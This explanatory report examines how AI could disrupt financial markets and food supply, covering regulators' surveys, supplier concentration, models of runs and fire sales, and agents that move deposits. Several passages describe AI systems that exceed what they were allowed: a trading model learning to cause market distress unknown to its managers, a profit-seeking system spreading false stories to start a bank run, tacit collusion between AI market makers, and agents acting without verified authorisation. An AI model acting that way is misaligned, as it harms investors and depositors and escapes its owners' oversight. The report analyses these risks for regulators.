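# How AI could disrupt food supply and financial markets, and whether the result could be catastrophic

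## How financial markets and food supply work, and where AI enters

Banks, traders, farms and supermarkets all use artificial intelligence (AI), and some let it act without a person approving each step. Regulators and researchers have asked what would happen if these systems failed, if criminals used them for attacks, or if thousands of them did the same thing at once. This matters because problems spread easily in both finance and food. One firm's forced sale can lower the value of what other firms own, and one missed delivery can empty a shelf of fresh food. No AI failure has yet caused a catastrophe in either system, and whether one could is disputed.

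AI in food supply and finance ranges from statistical models that predict how much chicken a shop will sell to large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and reason and act through language. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or moving money, rather than only giving advice. Systemic risk, the regulators' central term, is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads until the whole system stops working.

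Two groups came to the subject separately. On the financial side, the early landmark is *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The Board had surveyed AI in finance once before, in 2017, five years before the first popular chatbots. Its November 2024 report identified four weaknesses that AI could make worse: dependence on a few suppliers, trades that move together, cyberattacks, and models that their users cannot properly check. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) covered similar risks the following April. So did *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), which Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole.

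Concern about AI's risks to food developed separately, among researchers of catastrophic risk. Asaf Tzachor and colleagues, some of them at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published a study of AI in agriculture in 2022. Food regulators have mostly focused on safety instead. The FSA Science Council, which advises the UK's Food Standards Agency, describes its report on AI as the agency's first formal examination of the subject, and the report deals more with food safety than with supply. In *Getting into the doughnut*, Paulus, Obersteiner and Ranger (2025) apply the idea of systemic risk to the global food system and find important gaps in existing models, most of all in how they represent shocks that spread and grow to global scale.

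### Prices, leverage and runs

On an exchange, buyers and sellers send in orders, each with a quantity and usually a price limit, such as buying 100 shares at no more than £9.99 or selling 200 at no less than £10.01. A computer ranks the waiting orders by price, and a trade happens when a new order matches a waiting one. The price people quote is that of the latest trade. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 300 shares at £9.99, 200 at £9.95 and 500 at £9.80. Somebody who must sell 1,000 shares at once uses up all three orders, and the last trade is almost 2% below the first, even though nothing about the company has changed.

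Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and profit from the small gap between their two prices. They give a market liquidity, which means people can sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. But a market maker that keeps buying while prices fall loses money on what it has bought, so it widens the gap or withdraws, and liquidity disappears when sellers most need it. Exchanges try to contain sudden falls, such as the May 2010 "flash crash" in US markets, with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

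Borrowed money makes all this more dangerous. Leverage is the value of an investor's assets divided by the investor's own money. A fund with £10 million of its own and £90 million of loans can hold £100 million of bonds, at a leverage of 10. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, they are worth £95 million and the fund has only £5 million of its own money, so its leverage rises to 19. If its lender caps leverage at 10, the fund must sell £45 million of bonds, nearly half of what it holds. A fund that must return to leverage L after its assets fall by a fraction x has to sell assets worth x(L − 1) times the original value of its holding. At a leverage of 2, the same 5% fall would force it to sell only 5%.

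That sum assumes that the fund's own selling doesn't change the price. A large sale usually lowers it, and every other fund with the same bonds then takes a loss and may have to sell too. Economists call this loop a fire sale. A mild version took place in 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds cutting their leverage seem to have helped push up yields on French government bonds, which means they helped push down the bonds' prices. The effect on other markets was limited.

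A bank run works similarly, with depositors in place of funds. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money for years. Most customers pay no attention to the bank's health, partly because governments insure deposits. If something frightens them, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and even a sound bank can fail because it cannot turn its loans into cash in time. Cecchetti and colleagues add that a run on one bank quickly spreads to others, and that smartphones and social networks have already made withdrawals faster.

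Trading firms use AI to forecast prices and carry out large orders, lenders use it to judge borrowers, and insurers use it to set premiums. LLMs can search news and company filings for clues about where a share price is heading. A fire sale works the same way whether a person or a program does the selling, but AI can change how fast the selling happens and how many independent judgements are behind it. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore start from five familiar sources of systemic risk and ask which of them AI makes worse. Three have already come up: assets that banks cannot sell as fast as depositors can withdraw their money, many firms exposed to the same loss, and leverage. The other two are the web of debts between institutions, and services with so few suppliers that nobody can quickly replace one, such as the Visa and Mastercard networks.

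### A packet of chicken, from farm to shelf

A packet of chicken breast in a British supermarket begins as feed. A farmer growing wheat or maize for that feed may use an AI model that combines satellite maps, drone pictures and soil sensor readings to advise on when to water or fertilise, but most farmers do not. *AI & Global Food Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the share of US farms that practise precision agriculture, which is farming guided by this kind of data, at about one-quarter. Farms smaller than two hectares, which make up 84% of the world's total, often go without it. Chicken production also relies on three companies for nearly all poultry breeding stock, as Paulus and colleagues point out, and this dependence has nothing to do with software.

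At the processing plant, workers and machines slaughter, cut, pack and label the birds. The plant needs electricity, packaging and food-grade gases such as carbon dioxide, many of them imported. Its schedule depends on supermarkets' orders, which are based on forecasts of demand. Companies now use AI for these forecasts.

From there the meat has to stay cold until somebody cooks it. The refrigerated storage and transport that keep it safe are called the cold chain. Electronic controllers hold the temperature in each cold store. *Cyberattacks on food logistics* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, describes many such systems as out of date and open to outside suppliers over a network. A refrigeration controller is usually plain software with no AI in it, but an attacker can still use AI to break into one.

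The next stop is the supermarket's distribution centre, where software assigns each pallet to a lorry and plans the route. The same systems keep the records a lorry needs before it can leave. In *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable*, Alzuhair (2026) argues that these records have become as necessary as the food, because nobody can release, insure or sell a shipment that a digital system cannot confirm, even when the food is in the yard. His article is a commentary and doesn't count how often this happens, but a corrupted list of contents would be enough to cause it.

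Shops keep little or nothing in a back room because companies use just-in-time supply, timing deliveries so that shops and factories hold little stock. This saves money but leaves shelves dependent on the next lorry. *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that manufacturers and cold stores hold some stock, so the chain has a little slack before food reaches the shop. The UK government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* says low stocks compound the weakness of relying on suppliers in one region, as with sunflower oil from Ukraine. At the shop, AI may forecast sales and reorder stock, while electronic labels show the price.

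The food system depends on the financial system whenever a customer pays. If card terminals fail, a supermarket with full shelves can sell only to people who carry cash. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the failure of an AI system running a power grid or telephone network could also paralyse payments and trading, and so cause a financial crisis.

The UK government noted in 2021 that every part of the food supply chain, from manufacturer to retailer, relies on digital infrastructure, but not all of that infrastructure is AI. The Food Standards Agency has found uses of AI at all six stages of the UK food system as it divides it: supply, production, processing, distribution, consumption and waste. This doesn't mean that every stage depends on AI. Whether losing AI would cause a breakdown depends on whether people could still do the job without it.

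### Six routes to harm

AI could damage one or both systems in six ways, which differ mainly in what has to go wrong.

1. Many AI systems make the same decision at the same time. If lenders or traders buy the same model, or train their own on the same data, they may all sell together. The Financial Stability Board compared such a group to a single institution, since one shock hits every member in the same way. Firms can get there without noticing, because providers may not disclose what data they trained a model on. The effect could also run the other way if AI lets investment managers tailor strategies to each client and so makes trades more varied. In food, the counterpart would be rival shops whose forecasting systems all under-order in the same week.

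2. AI traders collude or manipulate prices. In research that the Financial Stability Board reviewed, pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competition would allow without exchanging any messages. The Bank of England raised a further possibility in 2025: an AI trading model might learn that it earns more when markets are in distress, and then act to bring distress about. Its managers might neither intend this nor know of it.

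3. A system that acts makes an error or has a badly chosen goal. It is hard to write down in advance everything that a firm wants its software to respect. The Financial Stability Board gave the example of a system built to maximise profit that bets against a bank's shares and then spreads false stories to start a run on it. That would be manipulation as well, so the routes overlap. A food company would more likely meet something duller, such as an agent that cuts stock too far because its instructions reward low storage costs.

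4. AI makes attacks easier. It lets less skilled people write malicious software and produce convincing fraud, and a company's own AI gives intruders something new to aim at. Defenders use AI too. The Financial Stability Board expected attackers to gain more in the short run, because banks adopt new tools cautiously and criminals do not. Yet most of the central bank security specialists in one survey it cited thought that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, would bring more benefit than risk to cybersecurity.

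5. Many firms depend on a few shared providers of chips, cloud computing or AI models. The danger grows with two things: how essential the service is, and how hard it would be to switch. A faulty update can be enough, with no attacker involved. The Board went back to the problem in a follow-up of October 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). A supermarket and its bank may rent from the same cloud company, in which case one outage could reach both.

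6. Investors lose money on AI itself. Here every AI system may work perfectly; it need only earn less than its backers expected. The Bank of England estimated that the largest data-centre builders would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In its own report that November the Bank of England called the financing "complex, circular and opaque" and judged that it made stress in one market likelier to reach another.

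Cyberattacks, outages at big suppliers and investment busts all happened long before anyone traded with a language model, but AI changes how often they happen or how large they are. Collusion that no human arranged and software that finds inventive ways to pursue the wrong goal depend much more on AI. Herding and collusion are mainly risks to markets, while food companies are more at risk from faulty systems, attacks and outages.

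### Disruption, crisis and catastrophe

Officials use these words loosely, and much of the disagreement about AI turns on which of them a writer has in mind.

A disruption is a failure or price swing that costs money and causes inconvenience but leaves the system working. The COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the 2025 cyberattacks on the retailers Marks and Spencer and Co-op all disrupted the UK's food supply. The National Audit Office found that companies turned to other suppliers and kept food available overall, mostly without material help from the government. Even when food is available, price rises are hard on poor households, and food prices rose by 19.2% in the year to March 2023.

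A crisis occurs when a system stops doing its job for a time and people outside it suffer. The threshold for finance comes from the Financial Stability Board's definition of stability. Disruptions to lending and other financial functions must be severe enough to harm the real economy (jobs, production and spending). A fall in share prices that reverses within the hour does not meet this threshold. The equivalent for food is a shortage so widespread that a government has to step in to get people fed.

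In this report, a catastrophe is lasting harm on a national or global scale, such as mass hunger or a long collapse of payments and credit. The British government's National Risk Register uses "catastrophic" for its highest category of impact, which would include a national power outage that caused food shortages, even if it ended fairly soon. Here, such an outage would count as a crisis. The National Audit Office notes that the country has not faced an event that caused its food supply to fail.

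Catastrophes of this kind have happened before. According to figures cited by Paulus and colleagues, the number of hungry people in the world passed one billion after the food and financial crises of 2007–2008, and COVID-19 added another 90 million in a single year. AI caused neither, so the speculative part is the link between AI and catastrophe. Attacks and outages have already disrupted both food supply and financial markets, and economists can show in models how AI trading might turn a shock into a crisis. Only argument supports the remaining steps, from an AI failure to hunger or a loss of credit that governments and central banks cannot reverse.

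## How much banks, traders and food companies rely on AI

The damage an AI failure could do depends partly on how much work firms have handed over to AI. Some reasonable figures now exist for finance, mostly from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank ran this survey, the fourth in a series, with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. Almost nothing comparable exists for food.

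### Who answered the October 2026 survey

According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, 196 firms replied to the regulators' survey, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 86% of them use AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators cautioned against comparing the years directly because the respondents and the survey's scope had changed. Linklaters' *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 results, counts 118 responses that year, mostly from UK banks, so some of the growth may come from the change in respondents.

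*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026), published while the survey was open, noted that answering was voluntary. Firms with AI projects have more reason to fill in a long form about AI than firms with none, and this would push the figure up. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real estate firms said they used AI, when the Bank and the FCA's latest figure was 75%. The government survey included property companies, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap. The new figure of 86% describes the firms that took part, not all UK financial firms, and the regulators present it that way.

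### What firms let their agents do

Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% used agents and another 14% planned to within a year. If none of the other 91 firms used agents, the share among all 196 would be about 43%. The regulators also asked how much freedom the agents had, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the same four percentages as DIGIT.

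| What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone on some matters but need human approval for others ("conditional autonomy") | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time ("broad autonomy") | 2% | 2 |

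A firm can appear in several rows, since it may run one agent that drafts advice and another that acts. The top row shows how loosely people use the word "agent". If it means only systems that act, at least 46% of firms use agents, but not necessarily 80%. The second row is also loosely defined. A program that freezes a bank card when a payment looks fraudulent acts within rules set in advance, and banks had such programs long before language models. One bank might report it as an agent while another with the same program does not.

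The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms. Even if those firms had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The figure also counts a small broker the same as a bank with millions of customers, so it doesn't measure how much money broadly autonomous agents control.

The agents' tasks are more reassuring. The most common kinds of agent help staff with office tasks or write code. About 16% of the firms use agents to communicate automatically with customers, and 34% either do so or plan to. No more than 9% use agents, or expect to within a year, for any of the most sensitive jobs, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

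*UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes the use of AI in autonomous trading as limited. The Financial Times reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a summary on a Chinese news site. These firms are large and influential, and their caution probably matters more to markets than the answers of a hundred mixed respondents. Also in November, traders told the trade publication Risk.net that trading by AI agents was still far off.

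But most of the other trades are automated too. Conventional trading algorithms have sent orders without human approval for decades, and a firm may not count them as AI agents when it fills in a form. Human approval also only partly protects against herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. If traders at 50 firms ask similar models for advice and usually take it, their trades can move together even though a person approved every one. The 80% who use agents for advice may therefore contribute more to herding than the 2%.

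Firms supervise these systems unevenly. Although 94% of the full-survey respondents have company-wide policies or standards for AI, only around half reported each of three practical checks: continuous monitoring, periodic reviews and tests for leaks. A rule that limits what an agent may do protects a bank only if somebody notices when the agent breaks it. The respondents' worries were mostly about cybersecurity. Some 57% rated the present risk of criminals exploiting AI-related weaknesses on a large scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. These ratings are the opinions of people who run the systems.

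### The Financial Policy Committee's judgement

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. In March 2026 it saw little evidence that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. Its view had not changed by 19 November. The *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) says that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions, meaning services whose failure would hurt the whole system, "continued to appear limited". The committee wants safeguards to keep pace as firms give agents more authority.

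Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description on its behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The survey found that few firms let AI agents trade or make payments, which supports a measured response. But it covers firms' plans only for the next twelve months, and the committee thinks change could come quickly.

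The committee also discussed agents that act for consumers. Companies in other countries have launched them, and some banks have restricted their access to accounts. A survey of financial firms largely misses this exposure, because a bank could truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents while thousands of its depositors use one that moves savings to whichever account pays best. The committee is concerned that such agents could respond to the same news in the same way, shifting deposits faster than banks can cope with, even if each does what its owner wants. Through Project Logos, the Bank is studying a related problem by using simulated markets to examine AI agents that manage investments.

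### How many firms share the same suppliers

Firms have gone much further in relying on outside suppliers than in letting AI act autonomously. Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms classed as highly material, meaning most important to their business, the outside share rose from 35% to 53%. The mix of respondents changed between the two surveys, but a rise of 18 points is large. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, as 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

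The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), put this share at 73%, a figure that is still quoted. It also put the top three providers' share at 44% for AI models and 33% for data. The two surveys worded the cloud measure differently, so the rise may not be a real increase in concentration.

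A share of relationships can also understate how many firms are exposed. If 100 banks each rented from one of the three biggest clouds, and 27 of them also rented from a smaller company, the big three would have 100 of the 127 relationships, or 79%, even though all 100 banks depended on them. The percentage doesn't show how the business is divided among the three. If they have equal shares, an outage at one affects about a quarter of the relationships, but if one has most of the business, an outage there affects far more firms. The percentage also doesn't distinguish a bank that stores old emails in a cloud from one that runs its payments there.

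Financial firms outside Britain also seem to rely on a few suppliers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, based on an international survey, found that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the industry. For AI, 76% of firms use OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic. These add up to 168%, so many firms must use more than one supplier. That could reduce the effect of an outage if a firm can switch models at short notice, which is easier for a tool that summarises documents than for one the firm has tested and tuned for lending decisions.

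Regulators are still working out which financial firms depend on which suppliers. Britain has a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers so important to finance that their failure could threaten the system, and the Treasury added five companies to it on 17 November 2026. From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report their important suppliers in a standard form, which should show the authorities where many firms rely on the same one. The committee expects the critical third parties regime to address only some of the risks from the most advanced AI. Recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft showed how a problem at one supplier can affect many firms at once.

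Firms can share an AI supplier without making the same decisions, and no published survey measures whether firms' AI systems make the same decisions. Two lenders can build on the same OpenAI model but approve different borrowers because they give it different data and instructions. Two funds with models from rival companies might still sell the same shares on the same morning. Suppose 100 funds use AI, and each buys or sells £1 million of one company's shares. If each decides independently, with buying and selling equally likely, most of the orders cancel out and the typical imbalance is about £10 million. If they all follow the same signal, the imbalance is £100 million. A survey would show that 100% of the funds use AI in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a regulator would have to feed the same market news into different firms' systems and compare the results.

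### The missing figures for food

No one seems to have asked food companies questions like these. For farms, the nearest figure is CSIS's estimate that about a quarter of US farms practise precision agriculture. Precision agriculture includes a lot of equipment that may not use AI, such as satellite-guided steering. The estimate also gives a smallholding the same weight as a large farm that supplies a whole region, so it doesn't show how much of the harvest depends on the technology.

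Data is scarcer further along the supply chain. The Food Standards Agency found AI in use in processing and distribution, but there are no figures for the share of processors, hauliers or grocers that use it, or for how many let it act without approval. Surveys of the whole economy don't fill the gap. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) covers how many British businesses use AI, how often and at what cost. Those figures don't distinguish a supermarket that orders all its fresh chicken with AI, which matters to the food supply, from one that only writes advertisements with it.

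One reason for the difference is that the Bank and the FCA supervise financial firms for stability and have asked them about AI since 2019, while food regulators look mostly at safety. Food companies would also need slightly different questions, such as how many orders go to suppliers without a person checking them, and whether staff could place orders by hand if the forecasting system stopped, and for how many days. It would also help to know which other supermarkets use the same forecasting software and whose cloud it runs on. A few chains sell most of Britain's groceries, so answers from about a dozen companies would cover most of what people buy.

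## Models of how AI traders could turn a shock into a crisis

Economists use models to study what could happen when firms' AI systems react to one another's trades. Surveys of how many firms use AI don't capture these reactions, and too few AI agents trade on their own for anyone to have observed them in a real market. A model is a simplified market on paper in which economists can change one thing, such as how fast some traders are, and calculate the result. It can show how a crisis could happen and which assumptions that requires, but not how likely a crisis is.

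### The choice to stay or run

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They assume that a bank or fund tries to make as much profit as it can without going bankrupt. In normal times bankruptcy is unlikely, so the firm focuses on profit. After a bad enough shock, it tries to survive by hoarding cash and selling risky assets. This hurts everyone who holds the same assets or relies on the same lenders, so each firm wants to act first.

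A large number of traders each choose whether to stay or run. Staying costs c, for example the interest on money borrowed to hold an investment, and brings in a larger amount, b, if there is no crisis. A trader who stays therefore gains b − c if the system survives and loses c if it fails. A trader who runs gets zero either way. The system's resilience is the share of traders whose exit would bring it down, so a system with a resilience of 0.3 fails once 30% have run.

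Suppose everyone knows that the resilience is 0.3. Whether the system survives then depends only on what traders expect each other to do. If they all expect the others to stay, staying is profitable and nobody runs. If they all expect the others to run, staying means a loss, so everybody runs and the system fails. Economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, because no trader could do better by changing only their own choice.

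In practice nobody knows the resilience exactly. Danielsson and Uthemann give each trader a private estimate that is slightly wrong, a method that the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied to currency attacks in 1998. This leaves only one equilibrium, in which traders run if their estimate is below some cut-off. A trader whose estimate is at the cut-off can't tell whether most others are more worried or less, and so treats every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. If the resilience is R, this trader expects the system to survive with probability R and expects to gain bR − c by staying. This expected gain is zero when R equals c/b, which is the tipping point below which the system fails and above which it survives. If b is 4 and c is 1, the tipping point is 0.25.

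### What AI changes in the game

AI may give traders better estimates of the system's resilience. This doesn't move the tipping point, but it brings the share of traders who run closer to all or none. Suppose the tipping point is 0.25 and estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. At a resilience of 0.28, 10% of traders run needlessly and the system survives. At 0.22, 40% run and it fails. If AI cuts the largest error to 0.01, nobody runs at 0.28 and everybody runs at 0.22. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to absorb small shocks and calm markets from day to day, but to make extreme events worse.

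AI may also give traders the same information. If they all see a public estimate that is accurate enough compared with their private ones, the two self-fulfilling outcomes return. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this more likely, because many firms buy data from the same vendors, such as Bloomberg, and adopt whichever model designs have worked best. A false story that reached every system at once could then push a sound market into a run. This works against the previous effect, in which better private estimates make a single equilibrium more likely. The result depends on whether AI improves private information more than public information, and the model assumes an answer without testing it.

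The third change is speed. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that an AI trader who tries to run always gets out, while a human succeeds only with probability p and is otherwise left in the same position as someone who stayed. If a share m of the traders are AI, the tipping point becomes:

(c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m]

If c/b is 0.25 and p is one half, the tipping point is 0.125 with only human traders, about 0.19 when half the traders are AI, and 0.25 when all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.15 would therefore survive with only human traders but fail in the mixed market. Slow human traders limit the run because those who try to leave but can't do not drain the system.

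The size of this effect depends entirely on p, which Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate. If people using phones and ordinary trading software already get out 95% of the time, replacing all of them with AI raises the tipping point only from about 0.24 to 0.25. Everyone in the game chooses only once, so it can't show how fast a crisis would unfold. Danielsson and Uthemann argue separately that a crisis could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, because the first to sell gets the best price and AI can decide and sell faster than people.

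### Forced sales when funds use the same model

Traders in the game choose whether to run, but a fund that has borrowed heavily may have no choice. The earlier rule for the size of its forced sale takes only a few steps to derive. Take a fund with assets worth A and leverage L, so that its own money is A/L. Prices then fall by a fraction x. The fund loses xA, which leaves it with assets of A − xA and its own money at A/L − xA. To bring its leverage back to L, it can hold assets worth only L times its own money, or A − LxA. It has to sell the difference:

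(A − xA) − (A − LxA) = (L − 1)xA

If the fund has assets of £100 million and leverage of 5, a 4% fall in prices forces it to sell £16 million of assets (4 × 0.04 × £100 million).

In a fire sale, the selling itself pushes the price down further. Suppose that ten such funds hold the same bond and that every £100 million they sell lowers its price by another 1%. These numbers are illustrative. If all ten use the same AI model, which sells whenever leverage goes above 5, they sell £160 million in the first round. The price drops by a further 1.6%, their leverage rises above 5 again, and they sell another £51 million. The rounds get smaller until the selling stops. The table gives the total fall in price, including the original 4%, when all ten funds sell and when only five do. The lower row assumes a market with fewer buyers.

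| Price fall caused by each £100 million sold | All ten funds sell | Five funds sell and five hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 18.6% | 8.1% |

Halving the number of sellers removes more than half of the extra fall, because smaller early sales lead to smaller later ones. The benefit is much larger in the market with fewer buyers.

However, the five funds that hold can do so only if their lenders tolerate their leverage, which by the end is 6.3 in the upper row and 7.7 in the lower one. If the lenders cap leverage at 5, the funds have to sell even if their AI model recommends holding. Variety in AI models therefore helps only when funds also differ in how much they have borrowed or how patient their lenders are. Real markets already look somewhat like the ten funds. In November 2026 the Bank of England described hedge funds with fairly high leverage pursuing similar trades in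 the government bonds of several countries, and said that in a severe stress their selling could pass losses to the banks that lend to them.

### Market makers that withdraw or collude

How far each sale moves the price depends largely on market makers. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has argued that AI could make them less dependable. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

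*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech at the University of Exeter, discussed "deep trading agents", which use neural networks to turn market data into orders. According to the news site FIN, the main dangers Hall saw were that such agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could diverge from the public good.

The table above illustrates this brittleness. Market makers already tend to withdraw when prices fall, and an AI system trained to avoid losses may learn to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. One firm that does this has little effect. But if most market makers have learned this from the same past data, they withdraw together, and the market could move from the upper row of the table to the lower one. The same ten funds with the same leverage would then cause a fall of 18.6% instead of 6.2%.

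AI traders could also collude. Suppose two AI market makers handle most of the trading in a share. While both keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, each earns £50,000 a day. If one narrows its gap, it takes most of the business and earns £90,000 that day. The other then does the same, and each earns £10,000 a day from then on. Undercutting therefore brings in an extra £40,000 once but costs £40,000 on every later day, so a system that counts its profits over more than two days does better to keep the gap wide. Each system could learn this through reinforcement learning, in which it finds by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The two systems wouldn't need to contact each other, which makes the collusion hard to prosecute. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, a report on the 2024 speech, says Hall raised the possibility of collusion that evades detection.

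This can last only if each system quickly detects when the other undercuts it and no new competitor offers better prices. These conditions are more likely in a market with a few large firms. Wide gaps mostly make trading expensive, which is bad for investors but not a crisis. Collusion becomes more dangerous when it moves prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. For instance, the speculators could buy first, wait for these investors to push the price up, and then sell to them. The investors would sell in turn once the price started to drop.

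Hall told Members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

### Agents that move deposits

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has applied similar reasoning to bank runs. His speech in Milan on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), discussed agents that move their owners' savings automatically, the kind that worries the Financial Policy Committee. A run could develop within minutes if many agents reacted at once to better interest rates elsewhere or to signs that a bank was in difficulty, as Now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) reports.

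Suppose a bank has £100 million of deposits and can pay out £15 million at once. AI agents manage £20 million of the deposits, and they all respond to the same bad news by withdrawing the money. If the depositors made the same withdrawals by hand, spread evenly over five days, the bank would not run short until the fourth day, which would give it time to sell assets, borrow from the central bank or reassure its customers. If the agents withdraw the money evenly over ten minutes, the bank runs short in less than eight minutes.

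Agents may also remove the protection that banks get from the inattention of most depositors. In the game, people who pay no attention always stay, whereas an agent checks every day. Deposit insurance gives an agent less reason to flee a failing bank, but no reason to ignore a better rate elsewhere, so it might move insured money that its owner would have left alone for years.

Barr said major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the banks could verify, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He did not describe any run that agents had caused. He also did not say how many accounts were affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), a blog post about the speech. He proposed safeguards including checks that a customer had agreed to each specific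 action and technical limits on what an agent can do.

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that some banking experts doubt such a run will happen soon, because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Inertia is a good reason for doubt while few people have given an agent control of their savings, but it becomes weaker as more people do, because an owner's inertia doesn't slow an agent that already has permission to act. The technical hurdles may last longer, since a bank can refuse instructions from software it can't identify.

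In his speech, Barr also discussed herding by traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data. He warned that a shared flaw or manipulated information could then disrupt whole markets, but added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's map of the risks

AI could also cause trouble in ways other than runs and forced sales. Cecchetti and colleagues, in a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, listed eleven existing features of AI and asked which of the five familiar sources of systemic risk each one makes worse. Seven of the eleven show how varied these effects are.

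| Feature of AI | Sources of systemic risk it worsens | How it could do so |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to monitor | All five | Firms and regulators miss indirect exposures until a crisis reveals them |
| Few providers | Four of the five | One provider's failure affects many customers, who cannot switch cheaply |
| Similar models | Four of the five | Firms take similar risks and react to shocks in the same way |
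| Opaque, which helps users hide things | Assets that are hard to sell quickly, shared exposures, links between firms | Business partners discover hidden risks late and rush to close their positions, as happened to the insurer AIG in 2008 |
| Limited to past data | Assets that are hard to sell quickly, shared exposures | Models underestimate rare losses, so many firms take too much risk |
| Untested legal status | Services with few suppliers | A court ruling disables a provider that many firms use |
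| Hard to explain | Assets that are hard to sell quickly | A surprising decision makes investors abandon positions that the AI recommended |

Nine of the eleven features worsen the problem of assets that firms can't sell quickly, and nine worsen shared exposures, the two weaknesses behind the examples of the bank and the ten funds. The difficulty of monitoring AI is linked to the most weaknesses, but it is almost absent from Danielsson and Uthemann's game, where every AI trader does what is best for its owner. A real firm might not know that its system was taking a risk the firm had never approved.

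Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with two links could be more harmful than one with four, so the number of links does not measure danger. They also give no probabilities. They argue that the risks come from how firms and societies choose to use AI and are not inherent to it, and that the same technology could help a bank find and manage its risks.

### Diverse models, faster corrections and human herds

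Much of the danger would disappear if firms' AI systems responded differently to the same shock. Some would buy while others sold, and the market would absorb the shock. This variety is stabilising in Danielsson and Uthemann's theory, but they doubt it will last, because firms tend to copy whatever works and smaller ones buy ready-made systems from a few vendors. Cecchetti and colleagues add that finance was not very diverse before AI. Risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and four suppliers already had more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems. An AI system that assessed risk independently could increase variety if it replaced one of these standard products, but the firm using it would still be bound by its lender's limit on leverage.

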